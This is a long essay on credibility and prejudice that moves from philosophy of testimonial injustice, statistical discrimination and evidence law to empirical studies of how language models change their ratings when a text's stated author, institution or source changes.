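Medina is clearly right that overrating one speaker can disadvantage another when the two contradict each other. Suppose two witnesses give opposite accounts, each with a likelihood ratio of 4. A juror who began undecided should remain at 50%. If the juror overrates one witness and treats her ratio as 9, the probability of her account rises to 69% and the other's falls to 31%, although the juror's opinion of the other witness has not changed. Fricker herself describes Robinson's trial as a zero-sum contest between his word and the girl's. When speakers agree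 or talk about different things, overrating one need not make the others less believable.

Davis argues that giving someone too much credibility can also harm them. In one of her examples, a man in a shop asks another customer where to find dryer sheets. She says she doesn't work there, and he replies that he knows, "but you're a woman!" In another, high-school students stuck on an algebra problem ask an Asian-American student nearby, because they have heard that Asian-Americans are good at maths. Davis also quotes the philosopher Uma Narayan, an Indian professor working in the West, whom people consulted about Hindi films, goddess worship and even Tibetan Buddhism, none of which she had studied.

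Davis calls the harm *compulsory representation*. Others include the speaker only as a representative of her group, so anyone who looked like her could take her place. She may also have to represent her group on demand, as when a professor asks the only black student in a seminar to describe "your experience" of an article about black men.

These people have a real complaint, but it may not be about how much credibility they were given. If the woman in the shop had known exactly where the dryer sheets were, the man's estimate of her knowledge would have been right, but his remark would have been just as insulting. Luzzi notes that some critics of Fricker have proposed cases of testimonial injustice in which the hearer gives the speaker the right amount of credibility. If these critics are right, comparing a judge's trust with a speaker's reliability will miss some injustices.

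### Dislike, statistics and mistaken statistics

Economists ask a similar question about employers who treat equally qualified people differently. In 1957, Gary Becker described *taste-based discrimination*, in which an employer dislikes dealing with members of a group and is willing to pay to avoid them. *Statistical discrimination* can occur without dislike, when an employer cannot observe how productive an applicant will be and relies instead on an accurate average for the applicant's group.

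In 1972 Edmund Phelps took the difference between groups as given. A year later Kenneth Arrow showed that expecting a difference can be self-fulfilling. If employers expect little of a group, its members have less reason to invest in training, and employers then find that they were right. In 1977 Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain considered groups whose members vary by different amounts. As with the pharmacy colleges, this variation affects how much an employer relies on the group's average.

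Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, add the employer who relies on group averages but has them wrong. Someone who sees only who got hired may be unable to tell this employer from one who dislikes the group. Suppose employers estimate ability by taking the midpoint between an applicant's test score and the average score of the applicant's group, and hire men whose estimate reaches 70. Men average 70, so a man needs a score of 70. One employer uses the same cutoff for women but wrongly thinks they average 60, so a woman needs a score of 80. Another knows that women also average 70 but dislikes hiring them, and hires a woman only if her estimate reaches 75, which also takes a score of 80. Knowing that women average 70 doesn't show which employer is which, because it rules out only accurate statistical discrimination.

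Researchers have mostly overlooked the possibility that discrimination rests on inaccurate beliefs. Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 papers on discrimination that ten economics journals published between 1990 and 2018. Of these, 102 found discrimination and 49 tested whether it came from dislike of a group or from statistical beliefs about it, but only seven tested whether those beliefs were accurate.

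They also ran an experiment in which some participants answered questions and others, acting as employers, stated the highest wage they would pay each of 20 of these workers. The employers saw details such as nationality, sex and age, but not how well each worker had done. They offered Americans less than Indians, although the Americans had done at least as well. When the researchers asked the employers what they expected, they said they thought Americans had done much worse, and this mistake explained most of the gap. Under the usual assumption that employers' beliefs are accurate, the gap would have been put down to dislike of Americans. After the employers saw the true averages, their offers to ten more workers shifted in the direction those averages implied.

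That last step helps distinguish error from dislike, just as showing a language model a newspaper's recent record helps distinguish an outdated opinion from a prejudice.

Accuracy doesn't settle everything, however. In Arrow's account, employers are right about the group only because they and others have treated it badly.

### Can an accurate generalisation be wrong to use?

Gendler (2011) argues in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias* that it can be impossible to be both rational and fair. Her example is a dinner that the black historian John Hope Franklin gave at the Cosmos Club in Washington in 1995, the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A white woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Very few of the club's members were black, while nearly all of its many attendants were, so the woman's guess that Franklin was an attendant followed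 the *base rates*, meaning how common each possibility was.

Gendler starts from the premise that a rational person takes base rates into account. In a society divided by race, some base rates differ between races. Someone who learns these differences will form automatic associations about race, even unwelcome ones, and must either let them influence behaviour or spend effort holding them back. The only way to avoid both is to ignore the base rates, which is irrational. As evidence that holding the associations back takes effort, Gendler cites experiments by the psychologist Jennifer Richeson. White students did worse on a test of self-control after talking to a black experimenter than after talking to a white one, and those with the strongest negative associations did worst.

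The argument is weakest where it moves from the group to the individual. As Franklin pointed out to the woman, all the attendants were in uniform, and he was not. Suppose the club had thirty black attendants for every black member, and that one attendant in a hundred was out of uniform at any time. A black man in a suit would then have only a 23% chance of being an attendant. The woman used the wrong base rate because she ignored his clothes. *Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* challenges the argument's psychology. It argues that people who have absorbed such associations don't always activate them, and can arrange their surroundings to keep them inactive.

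Sometimes there is no evidence about the individual, such as a uniform, to look for. In *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk*, Babic and Johnson King (2019) imagine a sound study of universities like your local one, which finds that 30% of their female employees are academics and 70% are administrative assistants. Your new neighbour Mary says she is about to start work at the local university. Do you have to think that she is 70% likely to be an administrative assistant?

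Babic and Johnson King say no. They argue that rationality tells you how to revise your opinion in light of the study but doesn't dictate your starting opinion, which may reasonably reflect how bad you think each kind of mistake would be. A person who would hate to underrate Mary can therefore end up with a more generous estimate without being irrational. But evidence soon outweighs a starting opinion. The study covered 500 women, so to think it even odds that Mary is an academic, you would have to have started out expecting 70% of such women to be academics, and as firmly as if you had already met 500 of them.

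Other philosophers accept the statistics but deny that they justify the belief. According to *moral encroachment*, how much evidence a belief needs depends partly on what is morally at stake. Basu, in *Radical Moral Encroachment*, argues for this from cases in which past discrimination has produced evidence for racist beliefs. The argument depends on two assumptions, that a belief can itself wrong someone and that the worse the wrong, the more evidence the belief requires. Evidence that would justify a belief about the contents of a parcel may then be too weak to justify one about Mary. On Sarah Moss's version, as Babic and Johnson King summarize it, a morally charged case raises the standard for ruling out other possibilities, such as that Mary is one of the 30%. Renée Jorgensen Bolinger argues that how bad a mistake would be limits when we may *accept* a claim, that is, rely on it without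 allowing for the chance that it is false.

Critics reply that moral reasons not to hold a belief do not show that it is unjustified. Basu (2021) accepts that defenders must show that moral considerations are necessary to justify at least some beliefs. A stricter standard for belief also might not stop a judge from giving Ines's word slightly less weight than Karl's, because the judge can do so without ever believing that Ines is unreliable. Under Moss's theory, degrees of confidence can amount to knowledge or fall short of it, so the theory is best placed to address this problem.

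Gardiner's *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* defends the traditional view that only evidence and truth bear on whether a belief is justified. A podcast interview, Journal Entries' *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment with Georgi Gardiner* (2020), summarises her position as being that racist beliefs are irrational because the evidence doesn't support them or because they involve errors in statistical reasoning, not because they are immoral. For example, someone who concludes from the study that Mary *is* an assistant has gone beyond the evidence, which supports only the belief that she probably is. This explains much prejudice without making truth depend on morality. But "Mary is probably an assistant" does fit the evidence, and a neighbour who believes it may still talk down to her. Gardiner can call that a fault in the neighbour's conduct, whereas Basu would say the fault began with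 the belief.

Endre Begby argues that even a prejudiced belief can be justified, because everyone has to learn from other people. If a boy grows up in an isolated village where everybody tells him that women can't reason abstractly, and no woman there has had any schooling, all his evidence supports a false belief. Meeting one brilliant woman doesn't refute it, since a claim about what women are usually like allows for exceptions. But this reasoning doesn't extend to a hundred exceptions, because each should raise the boy's estimate of women's abilities a little. If he meets many such women and his estimate doesn't change, he is resisting the evidence, and at that point he becomes prejudiced by the working definition used here.

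Jessie Munton finds a flaw in some accurate statistics. As Babic and Johnson King put it, people can misrepresent how general a statistic is. Most black men at the Cosmos Club were staff, but a guest who took this as a fact about black men in Washington would be badly wrong. An essay in The Philosopher reports Munton's related warning that unjust social structures have "gerrymandered" the evidence people encounter, in ways that can reinforce racist and sexist beliefs. Language models are especially exposed to this problem because they learn about groups largely from what people have chosen to write about them. But Munton's criticism doesn't apply to someone who uses a statistic only for the setting it describes. The study of universities like the local one, for example, covers the kind of workplace Mary is joining.

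### What a lawyer may say about a witness

The US Federal Rules of Evidence, as published by U.S. Courts, distinguish fair from unfair attacks on credibility. Suppose a church-owned hospital sues the maker of a drug pump, and a nurse testifies that the pump gave a patient the wrong dose.

Under Rule 608, the manufacturer's lawyer may call a former colleague to say that the nurse has a reputation for lying. The court may also let the lawyer ask the nurse whether she once falsified a timesheet, if that bears on her truthfulness. If she denies it, the lawyer can't produce the timesheet to prove that she is dishonest. The hospital may not call anyone to praise her honesty until the other side has attacked it.

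Rule 610 forbids the lawyer to suggest that the nurse's religion makes her less truthful, and it forbids the hospital to suggest that it makes her more truthful. *§ 22.13 Religious Belief*, a passage from a legal treatise, gives several reasons for the rule: religion is irrelevant to credibility, discussing it may waste time and unfairly prejudice the jury, and questions about it intrude on the witness's privacy and religious freedom. The last reason would hold even if a survey showed that members of some denomination lied more often than other people. It is consistent with the view that an accurate generalisation can still wrong someone.

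The nurse's religion may come up for another purpose. If she belongs to the church that owns the hospital, the lawyer may say so, because it gives her a reason to favour one side. The drafters' note in Justia's *Rule 610* (2012) gives almost this example. Rule 608's ban on outside proof doesn't cover bias either, as the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules explains, citing the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *United States v. Abel*. In that case, the prosecution was allowed to prove that a witness and the defendant belonged to a prison gang whose members had to lie for one another. Under these rules, membership of a group can count against a witness when it gives them a motive in the case at hand, but their religion can't be used as evidence of their character.

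### Nationality, profession, employer and financial interest

Suppose again that someone says one in 200 people who take a new drug develops liver damage. If all we know about the speaker is that he is Romanian, the theories differ on how to use that fact. Someone who cares only about statistical accuracy would use his nationality if it predicted correct statements about drugs, and would soon replace it with the speaker's own record. Fricker could accept this if the generalisation was sound and the hearer was ready to give it up. Basu would demand stronger evidence before anyone believed the speaker unreliable. Rule 610 doesn't mention nationality, but Rule 608 is about the individual witness's truthfulness, and a low opinion of his country can't replace evidence about that. His nationality might still show bias if the Romanian government were a party to the case.

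Using a speaker's profession is much less controversial. A toxicologist's training bears directly on claims about poisons, and Rule 702 allows experts to qualify through knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The danger is that professions also differ in the class and sex of their members. A hearer who believes a doctor over a nurse about something that only the nurse saw applies a generalisation about medical training to a question of eyesight and memory.

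An employer's name can be evidence of both knowledge and motive. A chemist who works for a drug's manufacturer has probably seen more of the trial data than an outsider, and has more reason to play down any harm. If the chemist reports a *high* rate of liver damage, both facts make the report more convincing. Prestige is a weaker reason for trust. If a famous university and an obscure one publish contradictory figures, any undeserved trust in the famous one means too little trust in the other, as in Medina's argument.

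All these theories allow a judge to consider financial interest, because it concerns this speaker's motive for making this claim. Under the Federal Rules, a lawyer can't use a person's liability insurance to show that they were negligent, but may be able to use it to show that a witness is biased. A judge can still discount a claim too heavily because of financial interest. If a toxicologist built a record of accurate statements while the manufacturer was paying her, that record already reflects any effect the money had. Unless she has more at stake this time, a judge who also trusts her less because of the payment is counting it twice.

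## Do models judge the same text differently when its stated author changes?

Psychologists studied how a stated author affects people's judgments of a quotation long before language models existed. In 1936 Irving Lorge found that people agreed more with a political quotation when it carried the name of someone they admired. Solomon Asch doubted that they were simply deferring to the name. In 1948 he showed students the sentence "a little rebellion, now and then, is a good thing", telling some that Thomas Jefferson wrote it, which is true, and others that Lenin did. Students who saw Jefferson's name tended to read "rebellion" as peaceful agitation, while those who saw Lenin's read it as revolution. The name changed what they took the sentence to mean, so they were not all judging the same claim.

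Geoffrey Cohen's "Party over Policy" (2003) tested the effect of loyalty to a group. Cohen described generous and strict welfare proposals to American students. Without party labels, liberal students preferred the generous version and conservative students the strict one. When they learned which party supported a proposal, they followed their own party almost regardless of the proposal's content, though they said the content had mattered most to them.

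Researchers now run this kind of experiment, called an *attribution manipulation*, on language models by showing them the same text with different stated sources. A model has no access to earlier requests unless the experimenter includes them in the new one, so the experimenter can ask the same model about the same text under every name. A person would notice that the text was the same.

### Opinions from "a person from China"

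Germani and Spitale (2025) ran one of the broadest of these experiments, published in *Science Advances* in November as *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*. They collected 192,000 ratings of 4,800 statements on 24 social, political and health topics. The ratings came from OpenAI's o3-mini, xAI's Grok 2, Mistral Large from France and DeepSeek Reasoner from China. All four companies have since released newer models.

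Their preprint, *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), describes the procedure and the detailed results. Each model wrote 50 short statements on each topic, giving the position it judged to be right. Each model then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements, from 0 to 1, under ten conditions. One condition gave no source. Four attributed the statement to a human, described either as "a person" or as a person from China, France or the United States. Another attributed it to an unspecified language model, and the last four attributed it to one of the models in the study, named along with its country.

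When the models saw no source, their average agreement with the statements was above 90% for every pairing of writer and judge. Germani and Spitale take this as evidence against the popular idea that models from rival countries promote rival ideologies. But the models had written the statements, so the collection probably contained few opinions that a mainstream model would reject. The main exception to the high agreement was Taiwan's sovereignty, on which DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement averaged 91.7% with its own statements and 56.3% with Grok 2's.

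All four models agreed less with a text when its stated author was "a person from China". DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement fell the most, by 6.18 percentage points compared with its ratings without a source. On the three topics in international relations (Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza), agreement fell by 24.43 points for DeepSeek Reasoner, 14.22 for Grok 2, 4.51 for Mistral Large (not statistically significant) and 2.64 for o3-mini.

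International relations made up an eighth of the statements but accounts for about half of DeepSeek Reasoner's overall fall. On the other topics, its agreement fell by about 3.6 points on average. The effect also varied within international relations. On Ukraine, its agreement with a person from China fell by 23.19 points. On Gaza, that agreement rose by 1.17 points, while its agreement with an American fell by 1.47. Mistral Large showed the same small reversal. Since each topic had the same number of statements, these figures imply that DeepSeek Reasoner's average fall on Taiwan was around 50 points.

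Germani and Spitale also picked out individual statements to show how far a rating could move:

| Judge | What the statement supports | Rating for "a person" | Rating with a nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | Taiwan's independence | 85% | 0% (China) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | Ukraine, against Russia | 95% | 15% (China) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | Independent media | 95% | 20% (China) |
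| Grok 2 | Universal public healthcare | 95% | 0% (United States) |

These are extreme cases, but they come with the models' explanations, which give some idea of what went wrong.

### Why did the Taiwan rating fall to zero?

Grok 2 wrote the Taiwan statement, which called for recognising the island as a sovereign state, citing democracy and self-determination. When told the author was "a person", DeepSeek Reasoner discussed how coherent the argument was and noted that it overlooked some complexities of the One-China policy, under which Taiwan is part of China. When told the author was "a person from China", the model rejected the statement because a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle.

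A general distrust of Chinese people doesn't explain this well. Such distrust should lower agreement on every topic, but naming a Chinese author had no visible effect on agreement about environmental topics and slightly raised it on Gaza. It also can't explain why Grok 2 agreed less with a text supporting public healthcare when the stated author was American. Some distrust may still contribute to the smaller falls on other topics.

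A mismatch between the speaker and the view fits the pattern better. In all four cases in the table, the model explained that the statement conflicted with the policy of the author's country. Beijing opposes Taiwan's independence, controls the Chinese media and is officially neutral on Ukraine, and the United States has no universal public healthcare system. Germani and Spitale also favour mismatch as the explanation. They suggest that the models assume people agree with their governments and judge the statement from that assumed point of view.

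If so, the model made two mistakes. It treated a person as a spokesman for a government, much as the people in Davis's examples treated a woman or an Indian professor as a representative of her group. It also judged whether a typical Chinese person would agree with the text, when the task was to report how far the model itself agreed.

An unexpected speaker could just as well have made the statement more credible, as when a chemist reports harm from her own employer's drug. A Chinese citizen who publicly supports Taiwan's independence takes a serious risk, which gives us more reason to think the opinion is sincere. Sincerity is hardly a reason to agree with an opinion less, though it doesn't make the opinion right.

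DeepSeek Reasoner may also have learned in training to defend Beijing's position whenever China is involved. In another test, it rated a pro-independence text by Grok 2 at 50% when no source was given, but at 0% when told that it had written the text itself, because the text contradicted the One-China policy. Its reasoning showed a conflict between assessing the argument and keeping to the official line. Such training could explain why its ratings fell furthest. It explains Grok 2's ratings less well, since Grok 2 has no obvious reason to defend either Beijing's policy or American private healthcare.

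A mismatch therefore best explains the general pattern, and a political rule may have made the pattern worse in DeepSeek Reasoner. The models' own explanations are weak evidence for either cause, since the reason a model gives for a rating may have played no part in producing it.

### A test of the mismatch explanation

*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) describes a test of this explanation on newer models. A general bias against a source would lower the scores of all its texts by about the same amount, and a worse text would score lower under every name. Neither source bias nor text quality alone can explain a gap between two sources that appears on one text and disappears on another.

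Loi found gaps of this kind in a preregistered study, whose plan he published before collecting the data. The study collected 2,976 ratings of six short arguments about American AI policy, German public borrowing and Swiss nuclear power. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave an argument based on national security an average rating of 0.64 when it was attributed to College Republicans, a student group, but only 0.36 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war organisation. It rated an argument based on civil rights almost equally under the two names, at 0.72 and 0.74. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 also showed gaps that depended on the text, but the much older GPT-4o showed only small gaps.

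CODEPINK would be an unlikely author of the national-security argument, so the result supports the mismatch explanation. But College Republicans also seem unlikely authors of a civil-rights argument, and GPT-6 Sol hardly marked them down for it. Loi concludes that no single rule penalises every source equally for departing from its side. The study didn't test the arguments without a source, so it can't show whether the model penalised CODEPINK or favoured College Republicans.

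In earlier, exploratory tests, Loi found that Claude Sonnet 4 lowered its rating of one argument and raised its rating of another when the stated author seemed unlikely to make the argument. It rated an argument for keeping Germany's constitutional limit on borrowing 0.65 without a source, but 0.60 when the author was Saskia Esken, a leader of the centre-left SPD, because the position seemed inconsistent with her party's. For an argument to loosen the limit, it raised its rating from 0.65 to 0.75 when the author was Christian Lindner, a well-known defender of the limit, on the grounds that conditions must be severe if even he had changed his mind. In these tests, all the names appeared in one conversation, so earlier ratings may have influenced later ones.

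If Lindner really changed his mind, that is a sensible reason to take the case for reform more seriously. It may also be sensible to doubt that Esken made the other argument, but that doubt doesn't weaken the argument's reasoning. Loi argues that models should answer these questions separately instead of combining them into a single score.

### Agreement with an opinion is not a probability

Whether countries should recognise Taiwan is largely a question of what ought to happen, so it is hard to treat a rating of 85% as the probability that a statement is true and use Bayes' rule to work out how far the author's nationality should change it. The rating might mean that the model accepts most of the reasons given, or that it accepts them all but dislikes the tone.

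The fall to 0% would make no sense as a change in probability, because it would require a likelihood ratio of zero. That ratio would mean that Chinese people would never support Taiwan's independence if it were right but sometimes would if it were wrong, which nobody could have evidence for.

No later event will show how often Chinese, French and American people have been right about Taiwan's status, so opinions like this also have no track record. Without one, we can't calculate how much of the change is earned sensitivity and how much is an identity effect. The experiment shows that the models' source sensitivity is sometimes very large, but we would need a further argument to call it prejudice.

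That argument is fairly easy to make for the Taiwan statement, because the statement gives its reasons, which are about democracy and self-determination, and they are equally good or bad whoever wrote them. It is weaker for some of the other topics. For example, someone from China may know more than most people about working conditions in Chinese factories, so a model could reasonably weigh that person's statement differently.

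### Posts by rival politicians

In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, published in the month before Spain's general election of 29 November 2026, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) reported an experiment closer to Cohen's. They collected 1,075 posts on X by the leaders of the three main parties: Pedro Sánchez of the centre-left PSOE, Alberto Núñez Feijóo of the centre-right PP and Santiago Abascal of the radical-right VOX. They removed the names of leaders and parties from the posts and showed models each post four times, once without an author and once under each leader's name.

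The judge was gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download. It played 791 fictional people, whose profiles described their lives and values but did not label them as left or right. For each post, the model answered whether the person would support the post (+1), be neutral (0) or reject it (−1).

Adding a leader's name lowered average support by 0.10 for Sánchez, 0.10 for Feijóo and 0.19 for Abascal. A fall of 0.10 is equivalent to one answer in ten moving down a step, for example from support to neutral. About two-thirds of the answers didn't change.

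The figures for Sánchez and Feijóo are equal, but people on the left and right reacted to the two leaders in opposite ways. The researchers separately asked the model to place each fictional person on a left-right scale. People on the left penalised Sánchez by 0.05, Feijóo by 0.12 and Abascal by 0.29. Those on the right penalised Feijóo by 0.05, Abascal by 0.07 and Sánchez by 0.13. On most topics, naming the politically closest leader reduced support only slightly, but posts about corruption lost support in every group, whichever leader was named.

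As Asch argued, changing a text's stated author can change its meaning. Sánchez was prime minister when the posts appeared, so a post attacking the government makes little sense under his name. Yeste and colleagues counted 46% of the posts as implausible under at least one leader, and the penalties were largest for these pairings. But the penalties were still 0.07 to 0.09 under the real author's name, so confusion about the author can't explain all of the effect.

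These results provide little evidence of which politicians the model itself trusts, because it was asked to imitate other people. If real voters react to a rival's name, a good imitation should too. The researchers compared the model's preferences with 48 monthly surveys of Spanish voters. The model ranked the leaders in the same order as right-wing voters in every survey up to December 2024, but in only four of the 20 since then, as those voters moved towards Abascal. The model's knowledge ends in June 2024, which may explain the later mismatch.

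Other researchers have tested politicians' names without asking the model to play a role. According to Yeste and colleagues, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025) found that a party label changes whether models classify the same statement as positive or negative. Yeste and colleagues also cite Elbouanani and colleagues (2026), who analysed 1.9 billion data points that differed only in the politician's name and found that models penalised right-wing politicians and favoured left-wing ones.

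### Famous and obscure universities

Reviewing a scientific paper is more like grading than deciding whom to believe. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) had nine models review 252 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They attributed each paper to authors at eight highly ranked universities and eight lower-ranked ones, and compared the scores.

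Every model favoured the highly ranked universities, although most comparisons were ties. On papers the conference had accepted, GPT-4o mini scored the paper higher with the famous university's name in 15.3% of comparisons and with the less famous one's in 6.2%. For Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, the figures were 25.2% and 7.4%. Differences between male and female names were smaller and varied by model.

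Some of these differences were enough to change a decision. QwQ 32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, would have accepted 21.4% of the papers that the conference rejected if they were attributed to a highly ranked university, but 17.5% if they were attributed to a lower-ranked one. Of the papers that the conference accepted, it would have rejected 3.2% with the highly ranked university and 7.9% with the lower-ranked one.

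Macharla Vasu and colleagues also calculated a *soft rating*, which averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each before settling on one. Ministral 8B, a small model from Mistral, gave tied final scores in 94% of comparisons, but its soft ratings favoured the highly ranked university in 68.6% and the lower-ranked one in 26.6%. They interpret this as a bias that training has masked. This is plausible, but a difference of a hundredth of a point is enough to count as favouring a university, so the percentages show how consistent the preference was rather than how strong.

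Some of the models' written reviews mentioned the university. One included the sentence "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign", referring to Carnegie Mellon University. Another raised the concern that an author at the University of Lagos might lack resources.

The models also gave higher scores to authors with 100 publications at leading venues than to authors with none. A publication list, unlike a university's name, is evidence about the individual author. But like Maria's earlier test results, it is no reason to change the mark.

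Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, tested GPT-4o mini on ten papers from *PNAS*, a prestigious general science journal. They replaced the real authors with 40 invented ones at Harvard, Stanford or one of two little-known public universities in the same states. The model reviewed every combination 50 times, first as an editor and then as a specialist reviewer, producing 402,500 responses. GPT-4o mini could still name the real authors for six of the ten papers until the researchers changed the titles and abstracts.

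A little-known university lowered the editor's quality score by about 1% and the reviewer's by 0.6%. The reviewer's rejection rate rose from 6.7% to 7.2%, but this was barely statistically significant. Average differences by sex and race were no more than 0.3%, although women fared worse relative to men at the little-known universities than at the famous ones. These effects are small, but a leading journal had already accepted the papers. Howell and colleagues expect larger effects on papers closer to rejection, where a small difference in score matters more.

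In Howell and colleagues' experiment, a university's name could give the model evidence about the work. They argue that the name carried no information because the text was always the same, but only the researchers knew that. The model saw one copy at a time and, like any reviewer, had to trust that the experiments had been run. It could reasonably think that a well-equipped laboratory was more likely to have run them.

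The results don't fit that excuse very well. Doubts about laboratories should matter most in biology, but the editor's penalty was largest in the social sciences, at 1.7%, compared with 1.1% in biology and 0.5% in the physical sciences. The researchers also had a related model, GPT-4.1 nano, write 8,000 CVs for the invented authors. It gave tenure (a permanent post) much more often to those at famous universities, although tenure is actually more common at universities that do less research. If GPT-4o mini makes similar assumptions, it may be relying on a mistaken generalisation, as the employers who underestimated American workers did.

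### Human and AI authors

The largest changes outside politics come from telling a model that another AI wrote the text. In *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one incident on a bus in 99 styles. They took 30 of the versions in English translation, had GPT-4 write its own version in each style, and asked 556 people and 13 models which of the two matched the style better. Some judges saw no author labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw the labels reversed.

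| GPT-4's version chosen | No labels | Labelled as AI | Labelled as human |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Reversing the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' by 34.3. Both figures combine the penalty for an AI label with the bonus for a human one. The models chose GPT-4's version about 20 points less often when it had an AI label than when there were no labels, and 15 points more often when it had a human label.

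All 13 models, which ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Llama 4 Maverick, were more biased than the average person. The original labels named Queneau, so his fame might have caused the bias. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with only the labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and found a similar effect. In a larger experiment, 14 models judged stories written by each of the 14, and the labels shifted their choices by 25.8 points.

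Judges had to pick one of two versions that the models found about equally good, so even a slight preference for human authors could decide many choices. But Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora (2026), in *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors*, found the same preference when models rated one story at a time. They had ChatGPT 4 write three stories in Italian in the style of Roald Dahl, and told four models that the author was a human, an AI or both. Across 3,600 questionnaires, the models rated the stories lower when told that an AI alone had written them than when told that a human had written or helped to write them.

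A reader may value a novel partly because a person wrote it from experience. That could justify liking a story less after learning that a machine produced it. But it has no bearing on whether a passage is a good imitation of Cockney, the kind of question Haverals and Martin asked. Even if AI writing were usually worse, that wouldn't matter here, because the model can read both passages.

The AI label affected judgments of opinions much less than judgments of style. In Germani and Spitale's experiment, attributing a statement to an unspecified language model lowered agreement by less than one point in three of the models and raised it slightly in o3-mini. The models agreed with nearly all of these statements anyway, whereas judgments of style leave more room for a label to change the result.

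Telling a model that a text is its own also affects its judgment, but not always in the same direction. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that model judges gave identical selections an average score of about 4.9 when they were labelled as the judge's own and 4.5 when they were labelled as another's. The true source made almost no difference. In Germani and Spitale's experiment, by contrast, three of the four models agreed less with statements they were told they had written.

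Newer models may be less sensitive to such labels, at least on moral questions. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) gave models a view on a moral dilemma and varied who was said to hold it. Models adopted the view far more often when the prompt presented it as their own earlier judgment, and this effect depended on the word "your". The effect was much weaker in the five newer models. The gaps that Loi found in GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 show that this improvement doesn't extend to every kind of judgment.

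## Which sources do models favour when they must choose between them?

When two sources contradict each other and a model knows only what kind of source each one is, favouring one kind can be a reasonable default. Most people would trust a civil registry over a stranger on social media about somebody's date of birth. But this default should lose its influence when the model has better evidence, such as a source's track record or an argument it can check.

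### Registries, newspapers and strangers

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested which sources models favour by default, using invented facts and sources that the models couldn't have read about in training. They showed 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, two tables about the same fictional person, building or product that disagreed on one detail. One table might give Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986, according to the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, while the other gave 14 August 1987, according to a social media user. The model then had to pick a date.

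To measure a preference, Schuster and colleagues first recorded how likely the model was to pick each date when neither table named a source. Suppose a model gives the first date a probability of 55%, and this rises to 75% when the first date is attributed to the registry and the second to the social media user. Its preference for the registry is then 20 percentage points. They subtracted the first figure because many models tend to pick whichever table appears in a certain position. They also showed every pair in both orders, and averaged the results over 7,440 pairs. Because the measure is in percentage points, it can understate a preference when the model is already nearly certain.

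All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one marked "No source available". Overall, they ranked government agencies highest and newspapers next, with named people and social media users at the bottom. Eleven of the models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. All 13 also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. This preference disappeared when the same numbers appeared as article IDs, so the models weren't just choosing the larger number.

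There is good reason to trust a registry about a date of birth, but less reason to trust it about eye colour, which was also in the tables. The averages don't show whether the models treated the two differently. Popularity is a weaker reason to trust a source than official access to records, although a large newspaper has more to lose from printing mistakes.

Personal characteristics had only weak effects. Most models slightly preferred women to men, older people to younger ones, and people with academic titles to those without. A title might be a sign of carefulness, but a person's sex has no obvious bearing on whether they know Sarah Kim's birthday, so the default defence doesn't apply to that preference.

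A model has no good reason to choose between two tables that are equally plausible and have no source. Yet when Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", most models still usually picked one of the tables. OLMo-2 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave the new option a probability of only 0.2%.

### Saying the same thing twice

Repeating a table was enough to overturn the models' preference for government agencies. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against two identical tables from two different social media users, and every model sided with the users. On average, the extra table moved their choices by 34 percentage points. The models may have been following the majority, so the researchers also tested a single table with both users listed above it. The models then stayed with the government, and the average change was 6 points.

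Showing the *same* user's table twice moved the models by 30 points, almost as much as adding a second user, so the models were responding mainly to repeated text rather than to the number of people who agreed. No sensible default could produce this result, because a copy of a report adds no evidence. People make a similar mistake, known as the illusory truth effect, when they rate a statement as more accurate after seeing it once before.

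Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The researchers then retrained Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. They showed an unchanged copy of the model each pair of tables without repetition, and trained a second copy to give the same answers when one table in the pair was repeated. Another part of the training kept the second copy's answers to ordinary pairs from drifting.

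The training used newspapers and named people as sources, and the test used government agencies and social media users. When the model had to choose between a government agency and an unsourced table, the training and an instruction to consider credibility together cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency. When the choice was between the agency and a social media user, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%.

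Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting duplicates before the model reads them would have worked just as well on these identical tables. On the open web, copies are harder to recognise, and some matching reports are independent, so a model that learned to ignore every matching report would lose good evidence. The method also preserves whatever preferences the original model had, justified or not.

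### Deferring to experts

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) asked four models yes-or-no questions and told them how others had answered, for example that nine domain experts had all said no. Other versions of the prompt attributed the answers to friends or to other language models. The researchers used 300 questions each on reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgment. They decided at random whether a group would be right, so experts, friends and other models were each right half the time.

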